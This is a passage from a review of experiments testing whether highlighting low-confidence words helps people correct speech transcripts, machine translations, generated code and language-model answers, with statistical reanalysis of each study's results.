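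Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, highlighted suspect words and added a command that moved the cursor to the next one. They concluded from simple experiments that both features could be valuable even with the recognisers of the time. Vertanen reports that the errors were simulated, with word error rates of 10–19%, and that participants had to correct all of them. The experiment therefore could not show whether highlights made people miss unmarked errors. Participants worked 13% faster with the highlights, although a mathematical model had predicted 46%, and the study did not report whether the gain was statistically significant.

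In 2006, Burke, Amento and Isenhour studied people correcting voicemail transcripts in SCANMail, a program that shaded words according to confidence, mainly so that people could skim a message and ignore the doubtful parts. Participants rated the shading 4.1 out of 5 for helping them identify mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues cite this study as evidence that highlighting can slightly improve accuracy, but Vertanen notes that it never tested the shading as a separate condition. The rating therefore shows that people liked the shading but not whether it helped them.

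### Finding marked errors and missing others

In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) separated finding errors from fixing them. Sixteen people dictated newspaper paragraphs of about 20 words. The software then hid the original text and showed the transcript, in which 8.5% of words were wrong. Participants clicked on every error they saw, and the software instantly corrected it using the original text.

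Each person corrected 20 paragraphs with confidence marks and 20 without. The marks were red underlines that grew more intense as the recogniser's confidence fell and were almost invisible above 0.9. The recogniser was of the older type that can also score possible missing words, so the software could show them as underlined gaps.

| Share of errors found | Without marks | With marks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
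| All errors | 81% | 84% | 0.39 |
| Errors with confidence of 0.9 or below (visible underline) | 81% | 92% | 0.001 |
| Errors with confidence above 0.9 (no visible underline) | 82% | 71% | 0.085 |

The marks did not significantly change the total number of errors found or the time taken, which averaged 9.7 seconds per paragraph with marks and 9.0 without. With marks, participants found more of the underlined errors but fewer of the unmarked ones. Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that participants trusted the marks and stopped checking the other words.

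The evidence for that second effect is weaker. The 95% confidence interval we calculated from the reported test statistic runs from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 2. Participants' success at finding unmarked errors also varied more when the underlines were shown, with a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 11. Some may have relied on the underlines while others kept reading everything. One participant who preferred the plain version wrote, "I read the whole sentence rather than focusing on single words."

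The percentages in the table imply that about 62% of errors had a visible underline, so out of 100 errors, the underlines led people to find about 7 more of the underlined errors and about 4 fewer of the others. Vertanen's thesis says in its conclusion that the system failed to underline only 3% of wrong words, which does not fit these results. The 3% seems to be the share of words without an underline that were wrong.

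More generally, suppose marks raise the share of marked errors that people find by *g* percentage points and lower the share of unmarked errors they find by *l* points. If *r* is the share of errors with marks, the overall change is

$$\Delta = r\,g - (1-r)\,l$$

In this experiment, *g* and *l* were both about 11 points. When they are equal, marks help only if they cover more than half of the errors. The nine recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested had an average recall of 52%, which would produce a gain of less than half a point. This figure is rough because *g* and *l* were estimated from 16 people and would probably change with the quality of the marks.

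Participants found 73% of missing words with or without the gaps for omissions, but only 19% of the errors were omissions, so the test was not very sensitive. They clicked on correct words slightly less often with marks than without, about 4 times in 20 paragraphs instead of 5, so they were not simply clicking on every underlined word.

When asked to choose, 69% of participants preferred the version with marks. Vertanen urges caution about this result, because people are reluctant to criticise a system in front of its designer, and some may have wrongly believed that the marks had improved their work.

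### Transcribers who could replay the audio

The participants in that experiment had just spoken the text, so they knew roughly what it should say. Transcribers usually have to listen to other people's speech. *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, by Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, tested marks in that setting in the mid-2010s. It also describes a small 2008 study by Luz and colleagues, in which people corrected transcripts slightly more accurately but slightly more slowly when editing software highlighted doubtful words and offered alternatives. The software added both features together, so it is unclear which one improved accuracy.

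Sperber and colleagues asked nine people, including skilled transcribers, computer science students and online workers, to transcribe segments of up to 15 words from four TED talks. Clicking on a segment played its audio. Participants typed into an empty box in two versions of the software and edited the recogniser's output in the other two. One version of each kind also showed the automatic transcript above the box, with words coloured from black to red as the recogniser's confidence in them fell.

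| Version | Estimated word error rate after correction |
|---|---|
| Automatic transcript, uncorrected | 17.6% |
| Typing into an empty box | 21.2% |
| Typing into an empty box, coloured transcript above | 14.4% |
| Editing the output | 13.1% |
| Editing the output, coloured transcript above | 13.4% |

The colours did not make people editing the output more accurate or faster. Seeing the coloured transcript helped people typing from scratch a great deal, but the colours may not have been the reason, because the comparison group saw no transcript.

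The experiment may also underestimate how useful confidence scores are. Sperber and colleagues had already used the scores to choose the segments most in need of checking, which had a word error rate of 21.2%, compared with 2.5% for the rest. The colours could therefore only help people tell right words from wrong ones within passages that already had low confidence scores.

When more than about 29% of a segment's words were wrong, people left fewer errors by retyping every word with the coloured transcript in view than by editing it, perhaps because they couldn't skip any words. However, editing was about twice as fast as typing from scratch.

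### Correcting a transcript as the audio plays

In 2025, Kuhn and colleagues set a more demanding task for 36 native German speakers from several universities. Each participant corrected three Whisper transcripts, with word error rates of 5.5–6.3%, in one pass while the recordings played, and could not replay the audio. The researchers chose this design so that differences in effort between participants would not hide any effect of the highlights.

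Every participant used three versions of the editor, in an order that varied between people. One had no highlights, one had a balanced number, and one had many. Participants were told in the editor that some highlighted words would be correct and some errors would not be highlighted.

| | No highlights | Balanced | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words highlighted | 0% | about 4% | 13–21% |
| Reduction in word error rate | 47% | 48% | 45% |
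| Odds ratio for changing a highlighted error (95% interval) | – | 2.64 (1.87–3.73) | 1.31 (0.84–2.03) |
| Rated quality of the transcript (1–7) | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Rated usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The differences in error reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77), but in the balanced version, people were much more likely to change an error if it was highlighted. The odds ratio is the odds of changing a highlighted error divided by the odds of changing one without a highlight. For example, if people change 64% of highlighted errors (odds of 64 to 36) and 40% of the others (odds of 40 to 60), the odds ratio is about 2.7, close to the reported figure.

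Highlights can leave the total unchanged by shifting attention from unmarked errors to marked ones, but there are other possible explanations. The transcripts averaged 466 words, with about 27 errors and 19 highlights each. In the tests on English recordings, about half of the words Whisper's scores flagged were wrong. If the same was true here, about a third of the errors were highlighted. The table shows two ways participants could have reached the same result.

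| Share of errors changed | Highlighted third | Other two-thirds | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 64% | 40% | 48% |
| The same errors without highlights, if highlights shift attention | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| The same errors without highlights, if the highlighted errors are easier to see | 64% | 40% | 48% |

Kuhn and colleagues appear to have compared highlighted and unhighlighted errors within the same version of the editor. This comparison cannot show whether people changed the highlighted errors because of the highlights or because those errors were easier to see anyway. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often people changed the same errors when the highlights were off.

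Without marks, participants in Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment found 81% of the low-confidence errors and 82% of the others, so the low-confidence errors were no easier to see. This supports the explanation that marks shift readers' attention, but Whisper works differently from the recogniser in that experiment and may give its lowest scores to words that also look odd to a reader.

The two measures also treat wrong corrections differently. If someone replaces a highlighted wrong word with another wrong word, the odds ratio rises because it counts any change to an error, but the word error rate stays the same because it falls only when the change is right.

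When the editor highlighted many words, the link between highlights and changes was weak and not statistically significant. A highlight appeared every two or three seconds on average. More than half must have been false alarms, because the editor highlighted at least twice as many words as were wrong. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlights, 10 found them irritating and 7 said they had started to ignore them.

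### Slowing down a spoken transcript

Smart speaker users have to check transcripts by ear. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) asked 48 people online to read 40 short sentences aloud. After each sentence, a synthetic voice read back the transcript from Google's recogniser, and the participant said whether it matched the original. Some versions of the test slowed the voice or played a beep first if the recogniser's confidence in the whole sentence was below 0.93.

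| Playback | Correct answers | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 s |
| Every sentence slowed | 76% | 5.4 s |
| Only uncertain sentences slowed | 85% | 4.9 s |
| Beep before uncertain sentences | 79% | 5.4 s |

Slowing only the uncertain sentences was significantly better than slowing all of them (p = 0.002). The comparison with normal speed is more useful, but that gain of five points was not significant (p = 0.1), as Nowrin and Vertanen acknowledge in their conclusion. The experiment therefore does not establish that sound works where visual marks have failed.

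If the gain is real, it may be due more to the task than to the use of sound. Participants judged whole sentences, and the warning covered the whole sentence, so they could not miss an error by looking at the wrong word, as they could with underlines. The warning was also fairly reliable. In a pilot study, the threshold flagged 85% of sentences with errors and 25% of correct ones. At those rates, someone who ignored the words and answered only by the speed of the voice would be right 75–85% of the time. Participants who heard the slowed sentences did about as well.

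Slower speech also gives the listener more time to check a doubtful sentence. But slowing every sentence did not help, and neither did the beep, which gave the same warning. People may need both the warning and the extra time, or the five-point gain may have been due to chance.

Finding the error within the sentence was much harder. Across all four versions, participants located 49% of errors but only 2% of the words the recogniser had added. This measure is closer to what highlights are supposed to improve, but there were too few errors to compare the versions on it.

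### Why marks have rarely improved accuracy

Weak confidence scores are consistent with most of the results. When marks miss many errors, reading the unmarked words even a little less carefully can cancel the benefit of the marks. Vertanen describes the scores in the 2008 experiment as at a break-even point, and Whisper's marks probably covered a smaller share of the errors in the live task.

*Early error detection on word level* describes an experiment in which confidence marks did help. Eight people with some experience of speech technology read transcripts from recorded dialogues, without audio, and deleted the words they thought were wrong. Half of the words were wrong. People classified words more accurately when shades of grey showed the recogniser's confidence in each word, and did better still when they could also see its five best guesses at the sentence.

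Marks are much more reliable when errors are this common. Marks with a precision of 29% when 6% of words are wrong would have a precision of 87% here if they detected errors equally well. The readers also had little other information to use. However, they always saw the plain transcript first, then the shaded one, then the list of guesses, so rereading the same sentence may explain some of the improvement.

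Time pressure probably mattered in the live task. Sperber and colleagues estimated that their transcribers spent about 1.8 seconds per word on editing before typing anything, plus 3.9 seconds for each word they typed. The recordings that Kuhn and colleagues used ran at about 0.4 seconds per word, with an error about every seven seconds. If people have time to fix only half of the errors, highlights can influence which errors they fix but not how many. But marks also did not improve overall accuracy in the experiments by Sperber and colleagues and by Vertanen and Kristensson, where people worked at their own pace.

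In the 2008 results, participants found 11 percentage points more of the low-confidence errors when these were underlined. Without underlines, they missed about a fifth of them. This counts against the possibility that readers already notice most of the odd words that the software marks. In the live task, participants left about half of the errors uncorrected, but nobody knows how many of these they had noticed and had no time to fix.

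The samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the 2008 experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of all errors found runs from roughly −4 to +10 percentage points. For balanced highlights in the live task, it runs from about −6 to +8 points if we treat each person's results with and without highlights as unrelated. If marks help people find three percentage points more errors, a repeat of the 2008 experiment would need about 160 participants, ten times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

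## Experiments with professional translators

Marking doubtful words rarely helped people correct transcripts, possibly because the marks were based on weak confidence scores. Researchers can test that explanation in translation by having several professionals correct the same machine translation, highlighting the words that most of them changed, and seeing whether these much better marks help other translators.

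Translation also lies between transcription and open-ended writing, because the source text fixes the meaning but not the wording. For example, a translation system turned "So why is it that people jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps?" into an Italian sentence about people having to "fare un salto in più", literally "make an extra jump". One professional translator changed the jump to a step. Another used "fanno i salti mortali", literally "they do somersaults", an idiom for going to great lengths. A third rewrote most of the sentence and changed "people" to "iPhone users".

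### Word-level quality estimation

Translators call correcting machine output "post-editing". Word-level quality estimation means predicting which words need correction without using a reference translation. *OpenKiwi* (2019), which presents software for the task, describes it as labelling every translated word OK or BAD. Labels also mark gaps where a word is missing and source words that the translation left out or got wrong. Omissions are easier to look for in a translation than in a chatbot's answer, because the source text shows what the translation should contain.

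Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, compared 14 signals on translations into eleven languages. They included the surprisal of each token and the entropy at each position. A third signal measures how much a token's surprisal varies when the network processes the same text several times with random units switched off. With *T* passes, surprisal *s* on each pass and mean surprisal *s̄*, the variance is

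$$\text{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t - \bar{s})^2$$

Sarti and colleagues used ten passes. The variance of a word's surprisal across passes should help to separate a free choice of wording from a lack of knowledge. Suppose a model is choosing between two good synonyms and gives each a probability of 0.5 on every pass. The surprisal is always 1 bit, so the variance is 0. If the probability of a word is instead 0.9 on half the passes and 0.1 on the other half, its surprisal alternates between 0.15 and 3.3 bits, and the variance is 2.5.

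They also tested XCOMET, a separate network that other researchers had trained on errors marked by people. It classifies each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. Adding up its probabilities for the three kinds of error gives a continuous score.

### Accuracy against human corrections

The table shows average precision, which is roughly the precision averaged over all thresholds. Random scores get an average precision equal to the share of tokens that people changed or marked as errors. QE4PE is an experiment in which the same team collected corrections from many professional translators. The Wikipedia and QE4PE translations came from dedicated translation models, and Aya23 is a language model with 35 billion parameters.

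| Signal | Wikipedia text | Aya23 translations | QE4PE translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variance of surprisal | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
| Largest XCOMET, labels only | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Largest XCOMET, continuous score | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Average human editor | – | – | 0.28 |

Token probabilities beat chance on all three sets, but not by much. On Aya23's translations, entropy at its best threshold had an F1 of 0.16. The averages that Kuhn and colleagues found for speech recognisers correspond to an F1 of about 0.5. Their task was easier because words were wrong about twice as often and each transcript had its own best threshold. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Results for Aya23 also varied by language pair: entropy had an average precision of 0.20 for Czech to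 Ukrainian, where chance was 0.05, but only 0.03 for English to Japanese, where chance was 0.02.

Variance was slightly better than surprisal, but it requires ten passes and access to the network. Sarti and colleagues could not compute it for Aya23 because its layers have no units designed to be switched off in this way.

XCOMET marked too few tokens to be suitable for highlighting. On the Wikipedia translations into Italian, its two versions had a precision of 51–60% but caught only 26–32% of the tokens that the editor changed. Sarti and colleagues warn that translators who trust such labels to be complete may overlook errors. With the continuous score, a designer can loosen the threshold to mark more tokens.

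### Disagreement among editors

The score for the average human editor comes from using one professional's changes to predict those of five others. The best trained model had a higher average precision, at 0.33 against 0.28, but this metric favours a continuous score over a person's yes-or-no decisions. The human editors had a higher F1 at the best threshold, at 0.41 against 0.37.

Both figures are low because professionals disagree about what to change. Six editors per language corrected the same QE4PE translations without seeing highlights. Individual editors changed 6% to 22% of the tokens in Italian and 7% to 34% in Dutch. With the same Dutch text and the same probabilities, surprisal had an average precision of 0.41 when tested against the editor who changed the most and 0.12 against the one who changed the least.

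An error in a translation is therefore partly a matter of degree. Some words would be changed by every editor, others by only one or two. Sarti and colleagues also counted how many editors had changed each token. As they added more editors, all the signals they plotted correlated better with these counts, and the correlation rose faster for variance than for the other good signals. A highlight could then show how likely a professional is to change a word, instead of marking it right or wrong.

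An unchanged word may still be wrong, since the editor may have missed the error. In the QE4PE experiment, professionals missed even serious errors.

### The QE4PE experiment

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) involved 42 professional translators, 21 for English to Italian and 21 for English to Dutch. For each language, three translators first corrected the machine output, and the researchers built highlights from their edits. Twelve others did the main task, and the remaining six judged the results.

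The 24 translators in the main task corrected 325 passages of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,800 English words in all, which the open-weight model NLLB had translated. Each translator worked with one of four displays:

- **No highlights.**
- **Human consensus.** Words that two of the first three translators had changed appeared as minor errors, and words that all three had changed appeared as major ones.
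- **Trained model.** The highlights came from XCOMET.
- **Uncertainty.** The highlights came from the variance of surprisal, with thresholds chosen to mark about as many words as XCOMET did.

Only three translators per language used each display. To balance the groups, Sarti and colleagues first timed everyone on a shorter task and then assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each display. They did not tell the translators where the highlights came from. After the main task, all 24 translators corrected a few more documents without highlights.

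The uncertainty display used variance instead of raw token probability. The team chose variance because, in a preliminary test against the consensus edits, it had an average precision of 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with 0.10 and 0.09 for log-probability. That test probably exaggerated the difference. In it, log-probability scored 0.18 on the Wikipedia translations into Italian, below the 0.25 expected by chance, whereas surprisal scored 0.34 on the same translations in the team's later comparison. The first test may have ranked words in the wrong direction, treating the most probable ones as the most suspicious. Because the display used variance, the experiment provides little direct evidence about highlights that an interface could compute from a model's token probabilities.

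### Effects on speed

No display made translators consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual than on the display, and translators who were fast in the preliminary task stayed fast with every display. Among the Dutch translators, speeds above 300 characters per minute occurred almost only with no highlights or with the consensus highlights, so less accurate highlights may slow down the fastest translators.

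The effect also seemed to depend on the text. The translators who had used highlights worked on the final documents without them, which gave a baseline speed for each translator. Compared with that baseline, two-thirds were slower with highlights on biomedical abstracts, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post. However, the final documents were different texts and contained only 50 passages, so some of these differences may come from the documents.

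The paper says that highlights significantly increased the Italian translators' speed. However, the statistical model it cites predicts editing time, and the coefficients for highlights in Italian are positive, which would mean that the translators took longer.

### Effects on what translators changed

Italian translators without highlights edited 5% of the characters, while those with highlights edited 12–16%. Dutch translators without highlights edited 14%, and those with highlights edited 9–11%.

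The experiment by Kuhn and colleagues on live transcripts could not show whether highlights caused the changes to highlighted words. Sarti and colleagues addressed this problem by projecting each set of highlights onto the work of translators who had not seen any. They then compared the edit rate inside and outside the highlighted text:

$$\Lambda_E = \frac{P(\text{edited} \mid \text{highlighted})}{P(\text{edited} \mid \text{not highlighted})}$$

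For the Dutch consensus highlights, this ratio was 4.3 when translators could see the highlights and 2.6 when they could not. Random highlights had a ratio of 1.1. So the consensus highlights fell on words that people tend to change, but showing them strengthened the association. In Italian, the ratio was 4.6 with the highlights visible and 6.0 without.

The reason for this difference becomes clearer if we use the published ratios to work out the edit rates on each side.

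| Share of characters edited | Highlighted text, marks visible | Same text, no marks | Other text, marks visible | Same text, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, trained model | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, consensus | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, trained model | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

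Italian translators who saw highlights edited both the highlighted and the unhighlighted text more than those who didn't. Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the highlighted text about as much as their colleagues without highlights did, but edited the rest much less. The Dutch result resembles the 2008 dictation experiment, in which people found fewer of the unmarked errors when other words were underlined.

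Sarti and colleagues think cultural factors may explain the contrast between the languages. A simpler explanation is that the groups were so small that one translator could skew the average. One of the three Dutch translators without highlights edited 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media text, while another edited only 2% and 7%. Leaving out the heavy editor would lower the average without highlights from 14% to about 9%, and the apparent drop in editing would disappear.

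### Effects on quality

The six judges in each language marked errors in 148 of the passages, both in the original machine translation and in every corrected version. The table gives the average number of errors per translator.

| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected machine translation | 150 | 134 |
| No highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Human consensus | 44 | 120 |
| Uncertainty | 119 | 84 |
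| Trained model | 99 | 134 |

In Italian, translators with consensus highlights left fewer than half as many errors as those without highlights, but in Dutch they left more. The uncertainty display came last in Italian and first in Dutch. With three translators per group, we would expect such reversals if individual skill and taste mattered more than the display.

Stylistic preference clearly affected the error counts. Dutch translators who used the trained model's highlights reduced accuracy errors from 72 to 59, but the judges found 57 style errors in their versions, compared with 32 in the machine translation, so the total did not fall.

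The team had planted 13 serious errors in the translations to get a measure that depended less on taste. In one, they removed the negation from a medical finding of no significant differences. In others, they swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms or replaced one enzyme's name with another's.

| Display | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% |
| Human consensus | 65% | 63% |
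| Uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
| Trained model | 62% | 60% |

Translators edited 16–20 percentage points more of the planted errors when they had highlights. This is the best evidence in the experiment that highlights improve the finished text. But each display's rate is based on six translators, so one who edited all 13 errors instead of half would raise a group's rate by about 8 points.

The gain may also not have come from marks on the errors themselves. The uncertainty display highlighted every planted error, but its users left 40% of the errors unedited and did no better than people whose displays missed more than a third. One corrupted acronym was unmarked in both the consensus display and the trained-model display. Translators without highlights never edited it, but those with the consensus display edited it 58% of the time and those with the trained-model display 25% of the time. Marks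 elsewhere may have made people read more carefully, or these groups may have happened to include more careful translators.

### Why better marks did not feel useful

In a questionnaire after the main task, most translators called the highlights reasonably accurate but did not think they improved speed or quality. Those who used the consensus highlights mostly agreed, and only one of the six said they made editing faster and easier. Others called the highlights distracting, and some said they had ignored them and checked every sentence because the highlights missed errors.

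The experiment's most important result for interface designers is that even highlights taken from professionals' own edits didn't feel useful, so a more accurate signal alone may not be enough. Professionals who plan to check every sentence against the source anyway gain little from being told where to look, and they lose time on each false alarm. Programmers have responded better to highlights that predict edits, so the obstacle may depend on the task.

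The translators may have underestimated how much the highlights helped. Most said that highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed, yet those who had highlights corrected more of the planted errors. In the transcription experiments, by contrast, people often liked marks that had no measurable effect on their accuracy, so in both cases opinions are a poor substitute for measuring the finished text.

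Even consensus highlights missed about half of what translators thought needed changing, much like the confidence scores of speech recognisers. Of the text that translators edited with this display, 45% was highlighted in Italian and 53% in Dutch. The highlights show what three other professionals would change, and the person using them may disagree.

An earlier experiment suggested that accuracy was the main obstacle. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output* (Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues, 2021), 16 professional translators and one student corrected 32 passages translated from English to German. Some highlights came from a real model with an F1 of 63.5%. The researchers simulated better models, with an F1 of 75%, 85% or 95%, by flipping some of the correct labels.

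On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the real model 1.5 for helpfulness and the simulated ones 3.25, 7 and 8. With the two best models, they also worked faster and produced translations closer to the reference. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that highlights need an F1 of at least 80% to be helpful.

Translators in the experiment always had highlights, so it could not show whether even the best highlights were better than none. The measure of quality was also partly circular, because highlights based on the correct labels pointed translators to the changes that produce the reference, and the researchers then scored the translations by their closeness to that reference. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

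Disagreement among editors makes the 80% target hard to reach in practice. In the QE4PE data, one professional's edits predicted another's with an average F1 of 0.41. A model could reach 0.8 against a single reference and still mark many words that a particular translator would keep. To avoid this, it would have to learn that translator's preferences or mark only the errors that nearly everyone would correct.

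With simulated highlights at the two higher levels of accuracy, participants preferred a scale of colours from red to green over plain red and green, even though the scale's extra detail contained no information. The scale was supposed to show the model's confidence, but the researchers had picked the exact shades at random within the red or green range.

Marks have been more useful when the job is to find errors without fixing them. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave translation evaluators error marks that software had made in advance. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of quality in the evaluations. Some of that drop could reflect a larger number of marks, since the software was designed to miss few errors. But an evaluator can also keep a correct mark without further work, whereas a translator who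 agrees with a highlight still has to find a better wording.

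## Experiments with people checking language model output

Professional translators gained little from marks, perhaps because they planned to compare every sentence with the source anyway. People who ask a language model for code or an answer often check much less, so marks could affect their behavior more.

### Programmers correcting generated code

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 30 programmers at a large American technology company to correct Python code written by Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. Each programmer did three short job-interview practice exercises, with 10 minutes for each, and could run the code and tests on it at any time. Each exercise came with a different display: plain code, code with low-probability tokens highlighted, or code with tokens that other programmers had edited highlighted.

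To build the edit-based display, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code, with six working on each exercise. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed or removed. They then set the probability threshold at 0.694 so that both displays marked about the same amount of text (205 characters for low probability and 203 for edits) and differed mainly in where the marks fell.

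One exercise was to write a function that converts a number to base 7. Codex's code was nearly right but put an extra 0 in every answer. The probability display marked "class", "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct. Such words begin new pieces of code, where a program could continue in many ways. The edit-based display marked only the extra 0, and deleting that 0 was enough for the code to pass all the tests.

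The code still mishandled a special case that the tests did not cover. Neither display could mark this fault, because the code needed to handle the case was missing. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based marks submitted code with the fault, as did three of the ten with probability marks and two of the eleven with plain code. Those with edit-based marks submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for those with probability marks and 7.5 minutes for those with plain code.

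In another exercise, Codex wrote its answer largely in Ruby, a different programming language. The probability display marked the opening "def", which is valid in both languages. It did not mark the Ruby keyword "end", the uncapitalised "true" and "false", or the wrong function name. The chain rule may explain this, since more Ruby is the likely continuation once a model has started writing Ruby. The edit-based display marked all of these errors.

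| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based marks than with probability marks (p = 0.003). They were also faster with edit-based marks than with plain code, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). They were not significantly faster with probability marks than with plain code (p = 0.51). The differences in tests passed were not significant either (p = 0.145).

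The time limit affects both measures. It stopped 70% of programmers from finishing with plain code and with probability marks, compared with 44% with edit-based marks, so the average times probably understate the benefit of edit-based marks. In two of the three exercises, everyone who finished in time passed every test, so the share of tests passed is largely another measure of speed.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also compared how often people edited the same tokens with and without marks. Programmers changed 65% of the tokens in the edit-based set when they could see the marks and 47% when they could not. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%, so those marks had little effect on what people changed.

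As a rough estimate, the published averages imply that about 23% of tokens had edit-based marks and that programmers changed about 13% of the other tokens whether or not the marks were visible. In the 2008 dictation experiment, by contrast, people seemed to find fewer of the errors that weren't underlined when underlines were shown. But the estimate for code counts all edits, including unnecessary ones, so it could hide a change in how many unmarked bugs programmers fixed.

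The edit-based display shows what a good signal could do, but a developer could not release it as a tool because it relied on six people's corrections to the exact code on the screen. A general version would have to predict edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on coding assistants' records of how users edit suggested code. Such a model would also learn people's style preferences, and it would fail to mark bugs that programmers usually overlook.

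The programmers gave even the edit-based marks only a neutral rating for usefulness. Some said they could not tell from a mark whether to delete the token, add something or rewrite the line. When shown alternative designs, almost all the programmers rejected exact percentages, but several liked shading with multiple levels.

### Medical questions with uncertainty for words, steps or whole answers

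A programmer can test code by running it, but someone reading a medical answer has to find and judge outside evidence. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. They all saw the same eight answers, four right and four wrong. One of the wrong answers was that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved spironolactone for treating acne.

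The experiment had four groups of 48 participants. One group saw plain answers, and another saw words shaded according to their token probabilities. A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with a percentage for each step, and the fourth saw one percentage for the whole answer. The researchers got the percentages by asking the model to state its uncertainty as a number. The displays differed in where the scores came from and how they looked, as well as in level of detail, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail.

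| Model estimate | Plain answers | Shaded words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

These figures are estimates from statistical models that account for differences between participants and between questions. Shading words raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (p ≤ 0.05), while the other displays did not significantly affect agreement. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The study compared three displays with plain answers on about ten outcomes, so one result at this level of significance could easily be due to chance.

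The paper also gives agreement separately for right and wrong answers. Here its model estimates differ from the figures in its results table.

| Agreement with | Plain answers | Shaded words | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, model estimate | 82.7% | 88.6% | 5.9 |
| Right answers, results table | 82.0% | 88.1% | 6.1 |
| Wrong answers, model estimate | 51.7% | 57.3% | 5.6 |
| Wrong answers, results table | 47.2% | 58.3% | 11.1 |

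Agreement rose about equally for right and wrong answers in the model estimates, but almost twice as much for wrong answers in the table. The effect of an answer's correctness on agreement did not differ significantly between displays. In both sets of figures, shading made people more likely to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Accuracy stayed about the same because half the answers were wrong, so the gain from accepting more right answers and the loss from accepting more wrong ones cancelled out. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and agreement had risen by the estimated amounts, accuracy would have increased by 0.9 × 5.9 − 0.1 × 5.6, or 4.8 points. That improvement would not mean that shading helped people find errors, because anything else that raised agreement by the same amounts would have the same effect.

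Word shading did not significantly change how often people opened an answer's links or searched the web. People who saw the reasoning diagram clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw plain answers. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the click rate with the diagram as 12–20%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources. The diagram did not make them agree with the model more often, and they were less confident in their own answers.

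Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores may explain why accuracy did not improve. But the scores in the whole-answer display separated wrong answers from right ones fairly well. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the four right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Among these seven, the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, which is an AUC of 0.92.

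A participant who saw the uncertainty percentages and rejected every answer above 50% would have been right on five of the seven questions, though seven questions are too few to judge the method. The group that saw these percentages was right on an estimated 61.7% of all eight questions, slightly less than the group that saw none. Some participants complained that they did not know where the uncertainty values came from, which would make it hard to choose a cut-off.

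### Choosing a car with an AI search tool

Highlights substantially improved accuracy in a task where each answer depended on a few numbers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two sport utility vehicles for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length.

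In their first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. Those with the AI tool took about half as long. But when the researchers chose a vehicle whose cargo space the tool tended to get wrong, only 47% of its users picked the better vehicle, compared with 93% of search engine users. The tool often gave the space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. None of its users asked about that measurement again after seeing the wrong figure.

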